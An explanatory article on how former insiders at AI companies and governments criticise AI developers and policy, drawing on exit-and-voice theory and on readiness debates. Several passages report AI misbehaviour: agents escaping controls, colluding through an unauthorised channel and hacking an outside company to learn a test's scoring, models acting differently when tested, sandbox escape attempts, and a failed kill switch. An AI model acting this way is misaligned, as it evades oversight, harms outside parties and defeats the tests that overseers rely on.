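# Criticism of AI developers and governments by former insiders, and its effect on AI governance

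## Who counts as an insider critic, and why does their knowledge matter?

Insider criticism in artificial intelligence is public criticism of AI companies or governments by people who draw on their experience of working inside them. Most critics are researchers and policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Other critics come from the White House or from bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government. Board members and contractors count as insiders too. The critics mostly question whether companies, governments and society have the knowledge, rules and capacity to handle much more capable AI safely. Their aims differ, and some former officials think governments already interfere too much.

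People move between AI developers and governments. Geoffrey Irving did safety research at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, and in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* he argues that governments should slow the race to superintelligence now. Dean Ball moved from government to a developer. He was the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and left the White House in August 2025. By April 2026 he was criticising the administration for strong-arming technology companies (WBUR, *Why America isn't ready for the AI revolution*, 2026), and two months later he took a job at OpenAI (Page, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*, 2026). He can still discuss the White House as a former official, but he now has an employee's interests when he discusses OpenAI.

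Chief executives are also insiders. *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, by Sanger and Volz, describes a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown. But the disputes over insider critics mostly concern people who, unlike Amodei, cannot change what their own companies do.

### Criticism, whistleblowing, leaking and resignation

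These people have done four different things, though the press tends to call them all whistleblowers. Public criticism means saying openly what is wrong, with or without confidential facts, as Ball did on the radio. Whistleblowing means disclosing non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. In 2024, for example, anonymous OpenAI insiders complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Leaking means passing on non-public information without permission, whatever the motive. In April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking. Resignation in protest means leaving over a disagreement and saying so, as Jan Leike did in May 2024 when he quit as co-head of OpenAI's Superalignment team and wrote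 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

One act can fit several of these descriptions, and then the two sides argue over which applies. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Korbak says in the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that his managers objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. METR is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a company's safety practice, and OpenAI itself had brought it in. OpenAI alleges a breach beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, but its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of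 trust’*, does not describe the breach. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether this was closer to leaking or to ordinary work. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was also unclear what Aschenbrenner and Izmailov had supposedly leaked.

The press sometimes uses the word "whistleblower" loosely, as it did with Jacob Coxon. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, having earlier worked at OpenAI, and told the New York City Council on 5 October that the companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes". The Jamaica Observer's headline was *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). But his central claim, that leading companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody gave them, is an expert's judgement rather than a secret.

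In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the "whistleblowers" had revealed almost nothing. The only specific allegation that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, made in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

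The distinction matters because a reader can, at least in principle, check a whistleblower's claim against the document or event it concerns, but has to rely much more on the person when weighing a critic's judgement. The law also treats some disclosures differently. It forbids employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing someone for a protected disclosure. Whether a disclosure qualifies depends on factors such as what the person revealed and to whom, regardless of how headlines describe it.

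A critic's warnings may be vague because the critic has nothing specific to report, or because a contract forbids the specifics. A confidentiality agreement bars people from revealing a company's non-public information, while a non-disparagement clause bars them from criticising the company, even with public facts. Departing OpenAI employees who refused such a clause once risked losing their vested equity (shares or similar rights they had already earned). Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Kokotajlo said he gave up equity to stay free to criticise.

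### The precedent at Google

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team together. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology that later powered ChatGPT. They worried about biased training data, environmental costs, and fluent text that misleads readers. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for staying and said that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru said Google had fired her.

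Mitchell publicly criticised Google and searched her work correspondence for evidence of how it had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company.

Much of this recurred in later disputes. The employee says the company is punishing an objection, the company says the issue is conduct or data security, and the company holds most of the evidence. Platformer described a wider pattern at Google, Meta and Twitter. Companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards, executives lose interest as commercial pressure grows, some of the staff go public, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and says its work is everybody's responsibility. OpenAI fit this pattern fairly closely in May 2024, when it closed the Superalignment team days after Leike resigned and said it was integrating the group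 across its research.

### What outsiders cannot see

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which deals with discrimination by algorithms, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal wrote of an "information asymmetry" between the industries that design AI and the public. Someone passed over by an advertising system never learns which job advertisements other people saw, and firms can keep the code secret as their property. Katyal therefore proposed whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy. One of her examples is Christopher Wylie, who risked liability under his confidentiality agreements when he described how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. Federal inquiries followed.

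The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is wider at frontier developers. An advertising system has users, and somebody may eventually notice how it affects them, but an unreleased model has no users outside the company. The company also holds the results of its safety tests and its records of what went wrong.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which much later criticism refers to, involved all three. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Sky News Arabia's *Former Google researcher warns of an AI pandemic* (2026) reports that METR's investigators found that about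 1,200 agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 joined the break-in. The investigators thought the main aim was probably to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI published its first statement on the incident (2026) on 21 July. Outsiders learned when the behaviour began only after the company published a technical report five weeks later. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reported that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

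The research organisations METR and Redwood Research produced a 91-page independent analysis. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of May and June, when the behaviour developed.

So in June, an OpenAI employee who understood those signs could have raised an alarm, while a regulator or Hugging Face could not have. But an insider's word deserves only limited weight, because OpenAI's staff had access to the evidence and still missed it, and most employees in a large company see only their own part of the work.

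OpenAI described the models' actions as misaligned. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, and failures of alignment are hard to fit into ordinary whistleblowing. An accountant who finds false books can point to the law her employer has broken, but a researcher who thinks a model is too poorly understood to train further usually can't, because many of the harms insiders fear lie in the future and much of the conduct that might lead to them is legal. The researcher can sometimes cite the company's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them, but the company can change that policy.

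California, Illinois and New York have passed laws aimed at frontier AI. These may narrow the gap, but a federal law could preempt, or override, them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin attacks a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. On his reading, it would bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin campaigns for more pressure on the companies, so his reading is hostile, but he could make it only because the text leaked.

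Outsiders can also have trouble seeing how government bodies work. The US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence is, on paper, an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, unnamed sources told the Associated Press that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026), which an organisation chart would not show.

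### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), described two ways people respond to an organisation that is getting worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or object and try to change it, which he called voice. A dissatisfied customer, for example, can switch brands (exit) or write to the manufacturer (voice).

Exit conveys little information. In a later essay on the book, reprinted in 1980, Hirschman contrasted the "rich and detailed" information in voice with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". Exit may not show that people are unhappy, because if dissatisfied customers circulate among equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains as many as it loses. Departures and arrivals could cancel out in the same way when AI researchers move quietly between rival laboratories.

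Hirschman also thought that voice matters most where nobody yet knows how to supply what people want. His example was day care for small children, where parents struggle to judge quality and providers are still working out what good care is. Alignment is in a similar state, so a detailed complaint may teach the developer something. He also expected people to speak up when the public interest is at stake. People who would simply stop buying food that tastes worse will protest about food that is dangerous. Some find speaking up in such cases rewarding in itself, which may help explain why a few researchers have accepted large financial losses to do it.

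A public resignation combines exit (leaving) and voice (speaking out). The statement explains why the speaker is leaving, and giving up the job shows that they mean it. Coxon did both at once. Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind in July 2026 and gave his warning in September, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Ex-Google worker adds to AI alarm* (2026). Insiders can also speak out without leaving. Hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a serving vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

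Leaving and then speaking out has drawbacks. Someone who leaves no longer sees new test results and new models, so their knowledge starts to go out of date. Their departure also weakens the objectors who stay, and Hirschman warned that voice suffers when an organisation's most valuable members are the ones who leave. By May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left OpenAI.

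Threats to resign can also work against the critics. When OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, about 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding his return, and most threatened to quit. He was back within days. No resignation over safety has affected a frontier developer so quickly.

Hirschman observed that Americans in public office are extremely reluctant to resign in protest, and most former officials who criticise AI policy have spoken up some time after leaving. Ben Buchanan, a special adviser on AI in the Biden White House, gave his assessment in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025, months after the administration ended.

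The table below lists the main public episodes. Silent exits are missing from it, since they leave nothing to record.

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Timnit Gebru, Google | Leaves after a dispute over a research paper; she says that Google fired her |
| February 2021 | Margaret Mitchell, Google | Google fires her, alleging that she took confidential files |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Google | The neural-network pioneer leaves so that he can speak freely about AI's dangers |
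| November 2023 | OpenAI's board | Dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days |
| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, OpenAI | OpenAI reportedly fires both for alleged leaks |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike, OpenAI | Resigns in protest at the company's priorities |
| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Publish an open letter on the right to warn |
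| Late 2025 | Ben Buchanan, former Biden White House adviser | Tells ChinaTalk that the US could lead in AI and still fail to put it to military use |
| April 2026 | Dean Ball, former Trump White House adviser | Criticises the administration's pressure on AI companies on WBUR |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Resigns with a public statement against both Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 3 October 2026 | David Robinson, OpenAI | The safety official announces his resignation in The Atlantic |
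| 9 October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | OpenAI defends firing them; they say that it punished them for putting safety first |
| November 2026 | Unnamed sources on the US AI safety centre | Tell the Associated Press that its staff informally report to the White House |

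## What do former AI company employees say is not ready?

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that the world wasn't ready either. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Brundage had worked at OpenAI for more than six years, where he led policy research and, by the end, advised executives and the board on "AGI readiness".

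He disliked the term AGI because it suggests a single line that a system either has or hasn't crossed. By readiness he meant being able to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and for people's benefit. This required OpenAI to be able to handle what it was building and the rest of the world to be able to manage the results, partly by regulating OpenAI.

Brundage claimed only that nobody was ready in 2024. He thought their readiness by the time it mattered would depend on the companies' safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problems turned out to be. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find his view controversial. The company offered to fund his next project and give it early access to models, without reviewing what he published. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence.

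He wrote that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board where the company's gaps were, but he did not list the gaps publicly, so outsiders had little to check.

Other former employees have been more specific, and between them they make four claims: alignment research is falling behind the models' abilities, the companies lack the culture, staff and procedures to cope, competition stops any one company from slowing down, and regulators and society are unprepared. Most make more than one of these claims, and they disagree about which problem causes the others.

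### Alignment research is behind

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He warned that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that could improve itself. The next day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes Hubinger as writing that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to. Anthropic itself had issued no reply to Coxon at that point.

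Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, also agreed, stressing that he spoke only for himself. He thinks nobody yet knows how to align these systems reliably, and that current methods can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Some coverage left out the limits of Hubinger's position. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent, a personal estimate that Financial Express later attributed to Anthropic. He considered the risk from current models low, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. He worries about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems that do not exist yet would help to build more capable successors, which would then do the same.

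Developers test alignment by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and watching what it does. The result is informative only if the model would behave the same way when it isn't being tested. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in October 2026, warned that the latest models may recognise a test and act to score well, then behave differently in real use (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested was "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

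If a well-aligned model passes 99 per cent of the tests, and a badly aligned model that recognises tests also passes 99 per cent, the developer cannot tell from a pass which of the two it has built. Robinson therefore wanted what he called new science, meaning ways to make sure models choose safely "when we aren't looking", before companies build anything much more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* lists this as one of his two remedies.

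Independent researchers can check parts of this by testing released models for signs that they recognise evaluations, and the companies publish some unflattering results. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports Anthropic's disclosure that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, in 1.5 per cent of test runs. Such figures show that current methods leave some bad behaviour in place, but nobody can yet test whether those methods will fail badly on much stronger systems.

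Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic respond that more capable models follow users' intentions better most of the time, but they accept that lapses can do more damage. For example, if the rate of lapses halves while the damage from each one grows tenfold, the expected harm is five times larger.

They also answer that stronger AI will help work out how to make its successors safe. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this argument two days before Coxon resigned. It has some force, because people can often check research that they could not have produced. But the plan relies on AI systems doing important work on their successors, which is the stage that worries Hubinger most. If the models can hide bad behaviour in tests, they might also do poor safety research that looks good.

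Not all the critics reject this plan. Jan Leike's Superalignment team at OpenAI set out in 2023 to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human expert. When he resigned in May 2024, he complained that OpenAI wasn't giving the work enough support.

### Culture, staff and procedures

In posts explaining his resignation, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership over its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024). The Decoder quotes him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power, which AI researchers need to run experiments.

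Leike's complaint about computing power is one of the few that usage figures could settle. In 2023 OpenAI promised the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The Decoder concluded that OpenAI had apparently not kept its promise. But only OpenAI has the usage records, so outsiders can only compare Leike's account with the public promise.

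Leike wanted OpenAI to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security and their effects on society. Fortune (2024) reproduced his closing appeal, in which he asked the remaining employees to "ship" the cultural change that the company needed. Altman answered that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do, but he did not mention the computing power.

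Staffing is easier to follow from outside, at least in part. OpenAI broke up Brundage's readiness team when he left, and its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, had gone by the time Robinson resigned. Outsiders can count departures, but it is much harder to tell whether the people who took over the work did it less well.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 gave outsiders even less to examine. He had built and led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. According to The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he had studied sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, and helped build defences against the use of AI for bioterrorism. The headline overstates his role, since he led one research team. In the letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several crises, including AI, and that staff at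 Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

He did not say what the pressures were or who gave in to them, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he had not specified why he was leaving. He proposed no remedy for the industry and planned to study poetry. His letter shows little more than that someone close to Anthropic's safety work was troubled. Later in 2026, after its own models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic acknowledged that safety and speed can conflict, saying it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*).

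Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in the same week as Sharma over the introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. In the New York Times, she argued that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", and that OpenAI was following the path of Facebook, whose early promises about users' control over their data had weakened as its advertising business grew (Tech Brew, 2026). OpenAI said that it would label the ads and that they would not influence ChatGPT's responses.

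Hitzig thought that advertising income would give OpenAI strong reasons to break that promise later, though she did not accuse the company of having broken it already. Among other remedies, she suggested binding rules and independent oversight of how the company uses personal data. People can see whether the ads carry labels, and researchers can compare the answers that accounts with and without ads receive. But those checks would only cover the present, and she was worried about what OpenAI would do in a few years.

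### Iterative deployment

Robinson made the most developed argument about culture. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. Brundage's team had led work on the first of those reports several years earlier, so two of the company's critics had been responsible for its public reports on model safety.

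Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. Learning from failures is tolerable when the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, but some failures would be too large to recover from. Robinson blamed a culture of extreme confidence and constant sprints from one launch to the next.

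The former OpenAI safety employee cited the Hugging Face break-in and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, a more recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. OpenAI's public launch dates show how quickly one model follows another, but outsiders can't see whether staff had to cut a safety test short to meet a date.

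OpenAI has defended iterative deployment for years. Altman argued in early 2023 that gradual releases give people and governments time to adapt to the technology and regulate it, and let the company learn from real use what it could not learn in a laboratory. This is a serious argument, and Robinson's objection doesn't remove the problem it addresses. If a company held its models back for years, the public might meet a very powerful system all at once, which would be a much bigger shock.

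But the Hugging Face incident does not fit either side's argument well. The model mainly responsible had not been released, so the public could not get used to it and OpenAI was not learning from customers. For the same reason, a slower release schedule would not have prevented the break-in. Robinson's criticism covers the incident only if it applies to trial and error in the company's internal research as well as in its products.

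In a reply to Robinson carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI said it was making sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. According to Mint, the company also said it was expanding its work with external evaluators and monitoring models in real time to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. The extra monitoring is relevant to the Hugging Face failure, but the rest of the reply assumes that OpenAI can tell in advance how much capability it can manage, and it had missed several warning signs before that break-in. Outsiders can confirm that a company has not released a model, but they mostly have to take its word about what it has stopped training and why.

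### Nuclear plants and airports

Robinson wanted frontier developers to run like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with redundancy and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He thought they should bring in safety experts from such industries.

Companies in both industries must meet strict requirements before they may operate. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, and it must show that the plant's safety systems would still work if any one of their components failed. Several physical barriers separate the fuel from the public, and the commission keeps its own inspectors at the plants. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve each airliner design. The manufacturer must show that no single failure could cause a catastrophe and that catastrophic failures of any kind are extremely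 improbable, which the agency takes to mean about one in a billion flight hours. In a simpler form of redundancy, pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio so that each can catch the other's mistakes.

AI companies could copy some of this now. They could require two people to approve any reduction in a model's safeguards, or give a separate team the power to stop a test. OpenAI's researchers were running a model with reduced safeguards when it broke into Hugging Face, so such measures might well have helped.

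The comparison is much weaker as a guide to the models themselves. Engineers can estimate how reliable an aircraft is because they know how often its parts fail. If two backup systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, but only if their failures are unrelated. A company might use one AI model to monitor another, but if both were trained in similar ways, the same trick may fool both, and the monitor adds very little protection. Safety engineers normally expect components to fail independently, but AI agents can message each other and act together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in the attack on Hugging Face.

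A pump also behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but Robinson noted that AI models can recognise tests. AI developers therefore can't rely on the kind of testing that makes nuclear and aviation safety possible. Robinson seems to have understood this, since he asked for new science as well as experts from other fields.

Another problem with Robinson's claim that "the time for trial and error is over" is that people in nuclear power and aviation learned much of what they know from accidents. Tom's Hardware pointed out that these disasters killed thousands of people. Robinson could answer that AI developers should use those lessons to avoid similar disasters, and that losing control of AI would do much more harm than any one meltdown. But nobody knows which of the lessons will apply to AI.

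Aviation also shows how commercial pressure can undermine careful procedures. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus, and the regulator had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft for many months. Governments can act against AI models too. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline. That falls far short of having on-site inspectors and a published standard that a design must meet before use.

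Robinson wrote that people needed to look deeper than "specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, though Engadget described him in a headline as calling for regulation. His examples, nuclear operators and airlines, suggest that regulation matters too, because they have both strong safety cultures and regulators who can shut them down.

### Competition

Brundage explained why companies might cut corners even if their staff cared about safety. Two developers might both prefer to spend another three months testing their next models, and each would wait if it could be sure that the other would. But neither can see how well its rival is testing, and the rival might promise to wait and then change its mind. A company that waits alone could lose customers and investors, so both release early with less testing than they wanted.

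Brundage accepted that some commercial incentives favour safety, since customers tend to abandon a product that keeps failing. But he thought these incentives were too weak for risks that are new, ambiguous, spread across many people, or unlikely but enormous. He proposed regulation, together with research into how a company could prove it was being careful without revealing valuable or dangerous technical secrets. Countries face the same difficulty when they have to show each other that they are complying with arms limits.

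Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, made a similar argument in January 2025, a couple of months after he left. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, Fortune (2025) reported. He posted that no lab had solved alignment, and that even a responsible company would face rivals willing to cut corners to catch up, which pushed everyone to go faster. He wanted the companies to be candid about the regulation needed to stop this. Adler reasoned from the companies' situation and revealed nothing confidential, so readers can judge the argument for themselves.

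Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. He told Axios that people sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing on.

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". When he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, he had no particular breach of Anthropic's rules to report, and his complaint against it was mainly that it was racing at all.

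In February 2026, The Next Web notes, Anthropic abandoned its safety framework's unilateral commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the framework, and the change is what one would expect from Adler's argument.

Both companies have since taken steps to pause training, after their models broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, so a developer evidently can slow down by itself for a while. But Nolan reports that on 28 August OpenAI started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a few weeks' pause after an accident is much easier to explain to investors than an indefinite one while rivals keep going.

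Executives now largely accept this description of their position. Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Tom's Hardware. Pachocki favoured voluntary slowdowns and binding rules that might make every company move more carefully. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, some of them senior, had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, calling Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that if a lab's experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and pointed out that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what rogue agents do.

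Huang sells most of the chips these companies use, so he has an obvious interest in their not slowing down, but his point about liability still deserves an answer. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. Liability works reasonably well for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, where a victim can sue, but badly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it. Brundage thought commercial incentives would miss that sort of risk.

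Leike and Robinson want companies to take the danger more seriously, but if Coxon's account of Anthropic is right, its staff already do and are racing anyway. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic two years later. Robinson might reply that understanding a danger is only part of a safety culture, and that Anthropic could still lack the redundancy and patience he has in mind. Even so, a company with that patience would have to survive competition from companies without it.

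The critics also give different advice to people who work at these companies. Brundage thought many or most people who could work at OpenAI should, because the law determined little of what the companies did, so employees' attitudes mattered a great deal. Coxon urged researchers to call for different conditions rather than just carry on with their work. Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found that close to impossible at the speed the company was moving.

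### Regulators and society

Brundage gave the fullest account of what governments lacked. He expected dozens of companies to have systems capable of causing a catastrophe within a few years at most, which left little time to set up new institutions. He therefore wanted officials to use the powers they already had and to implement existing laws well, such as the European Union's AI Act. He asked Congress to properly fund the AI Safety Institute, so that the US government could think clearly about AI policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips and which he considered severely understaffed. Outsiders can check such complaints more easily than almost any of the critics' other claims, because budgets and staff numbers are usually public.

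He also thought that public discussion lagged behind what people inside the companies knew. Developers had found that they could get better results by giving a model more computing power while it answered a question, as well as during training. In 2024, analysts outside the companies had only just begun to discuss this seriously. A regulation that counts only the computing power used in training would miss some of the improvement.

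He believed that public information was enough to justify a sense of urgency, and he saw no large gap between what the companies had in their laboratories and what the public could use. His reassurance about the gap has held up less well, because the Hugging Face incident involved a model that no member of the public had used.

Brundage's idea of readiness covered ordinary life as well as catastrophes. He thought AI might produce enough wealth within years for people to retire early and live well, if governments shared it fairly. Before that, he expected AI to take over tasks that people do remotely, and he worried about those who badly needed the work. He also warned that people who could afford the best AI might gain an advantage over those who could not. Hitzig's concern about advertising belongs with these nearer problems. Coxon and Robinson wrote mainly about losing control of AI, and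 a government could be well prepared for one of these sets of problems but not the other.

He once thought that forecasting when AI would reach a given level was a poor use of time, because most of the sensible policies were the same regardless of the date. By 2024 he believed that most policymakers would not act unless AI seemed urgent, and he compared the situation to the many warnings about pandemics before Covid. One reason he gave for leaving the industry was that people often dismissed claims of urgency as hype when they came from inside it.

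Part of Coxon's complaint about society, as The Next Web summarises it, was that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop technology this dangerous. Forlini (2026) objected that he had not said what anyone was supposed to do about it, which is a little unfair. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reports that Coxon thought the Hugging Face break-in had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a slower pace. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he also said that preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. However, these are steps for companies and governments, and an ordinary reader of his posts could do little with them.

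Brundage wanted the debate about the pace of AI progress to go beyond whether to accelerate or pause, and to consider the benefits of carrying on as well as the risks. He also rejected the idea that democracies should race autocracies to build powerful AI. He thought it very likely that Western countries would stay ahead of China, but that autocracies would still have enough chips and know-how to build very sophisticated systems, so the two sides would need to cooperate in any case.

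Robinson's position is closer to Coxon's than his doubts about new laws might suggest. If companies must wait for new science before they build anything significantly more capable, they have to stop until that science arrives. Somebody would have to judge when the science was good enough, and if the companies did this themselves, they would be under the same competitive pressure that Adler and Coxon describe.

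## What do former officials say about governments' readiness?

Governments could judge AI models if companies are under too much pressure to judge their own fairly, but most former officials who have spoken publicly doubt that governments are ready. Some want governments to do far more, while others worry about how governments use the powers they already have.

Ben Buchanan, the former Biden adviser, and Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, share both concerns to some degree. In a joint New York Times essay in May 2026, which also appeared as the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I.* (2026), they argued that AI posed immediate risks to national security and that the United States had no strong plan for dealing with them. They complained that Washington lacked urgency, and expected AI systems to outgrow the government's ability to manage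 them if that continued. They criticized Congress more than the Trump administration, because Congress had passed no law to manage AI's risks or to control China's access to the technology.

They wanted tighter export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and a crackdown on smuggling. They also wanted the United States to cooperate with China against dangers that threaten everyone, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. At home, they asked Congress to make developers submit their safety claims and procedures to independent auditors, under government supervision.

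The two men say they "disagree on plenty" (quoted in AI Law Wiki, 2026), and their separate interviews show some of the differences. Buchanan worries a lot that the government will be too slow to use AI itself. He told ChinaTalk that the Pentagon could repeat the mistake of armies that invented the tank and then failed to use it well. He wanted a "Rickover of AI", after Hyman Rickover, the admiral who pushed the US Navy into nuclear propulsion. He thinks America's lead in computing power gives the country time but doesn't make it safe, and that the lead will disappear unless the government gets enough power plants built and enforces its own rules.

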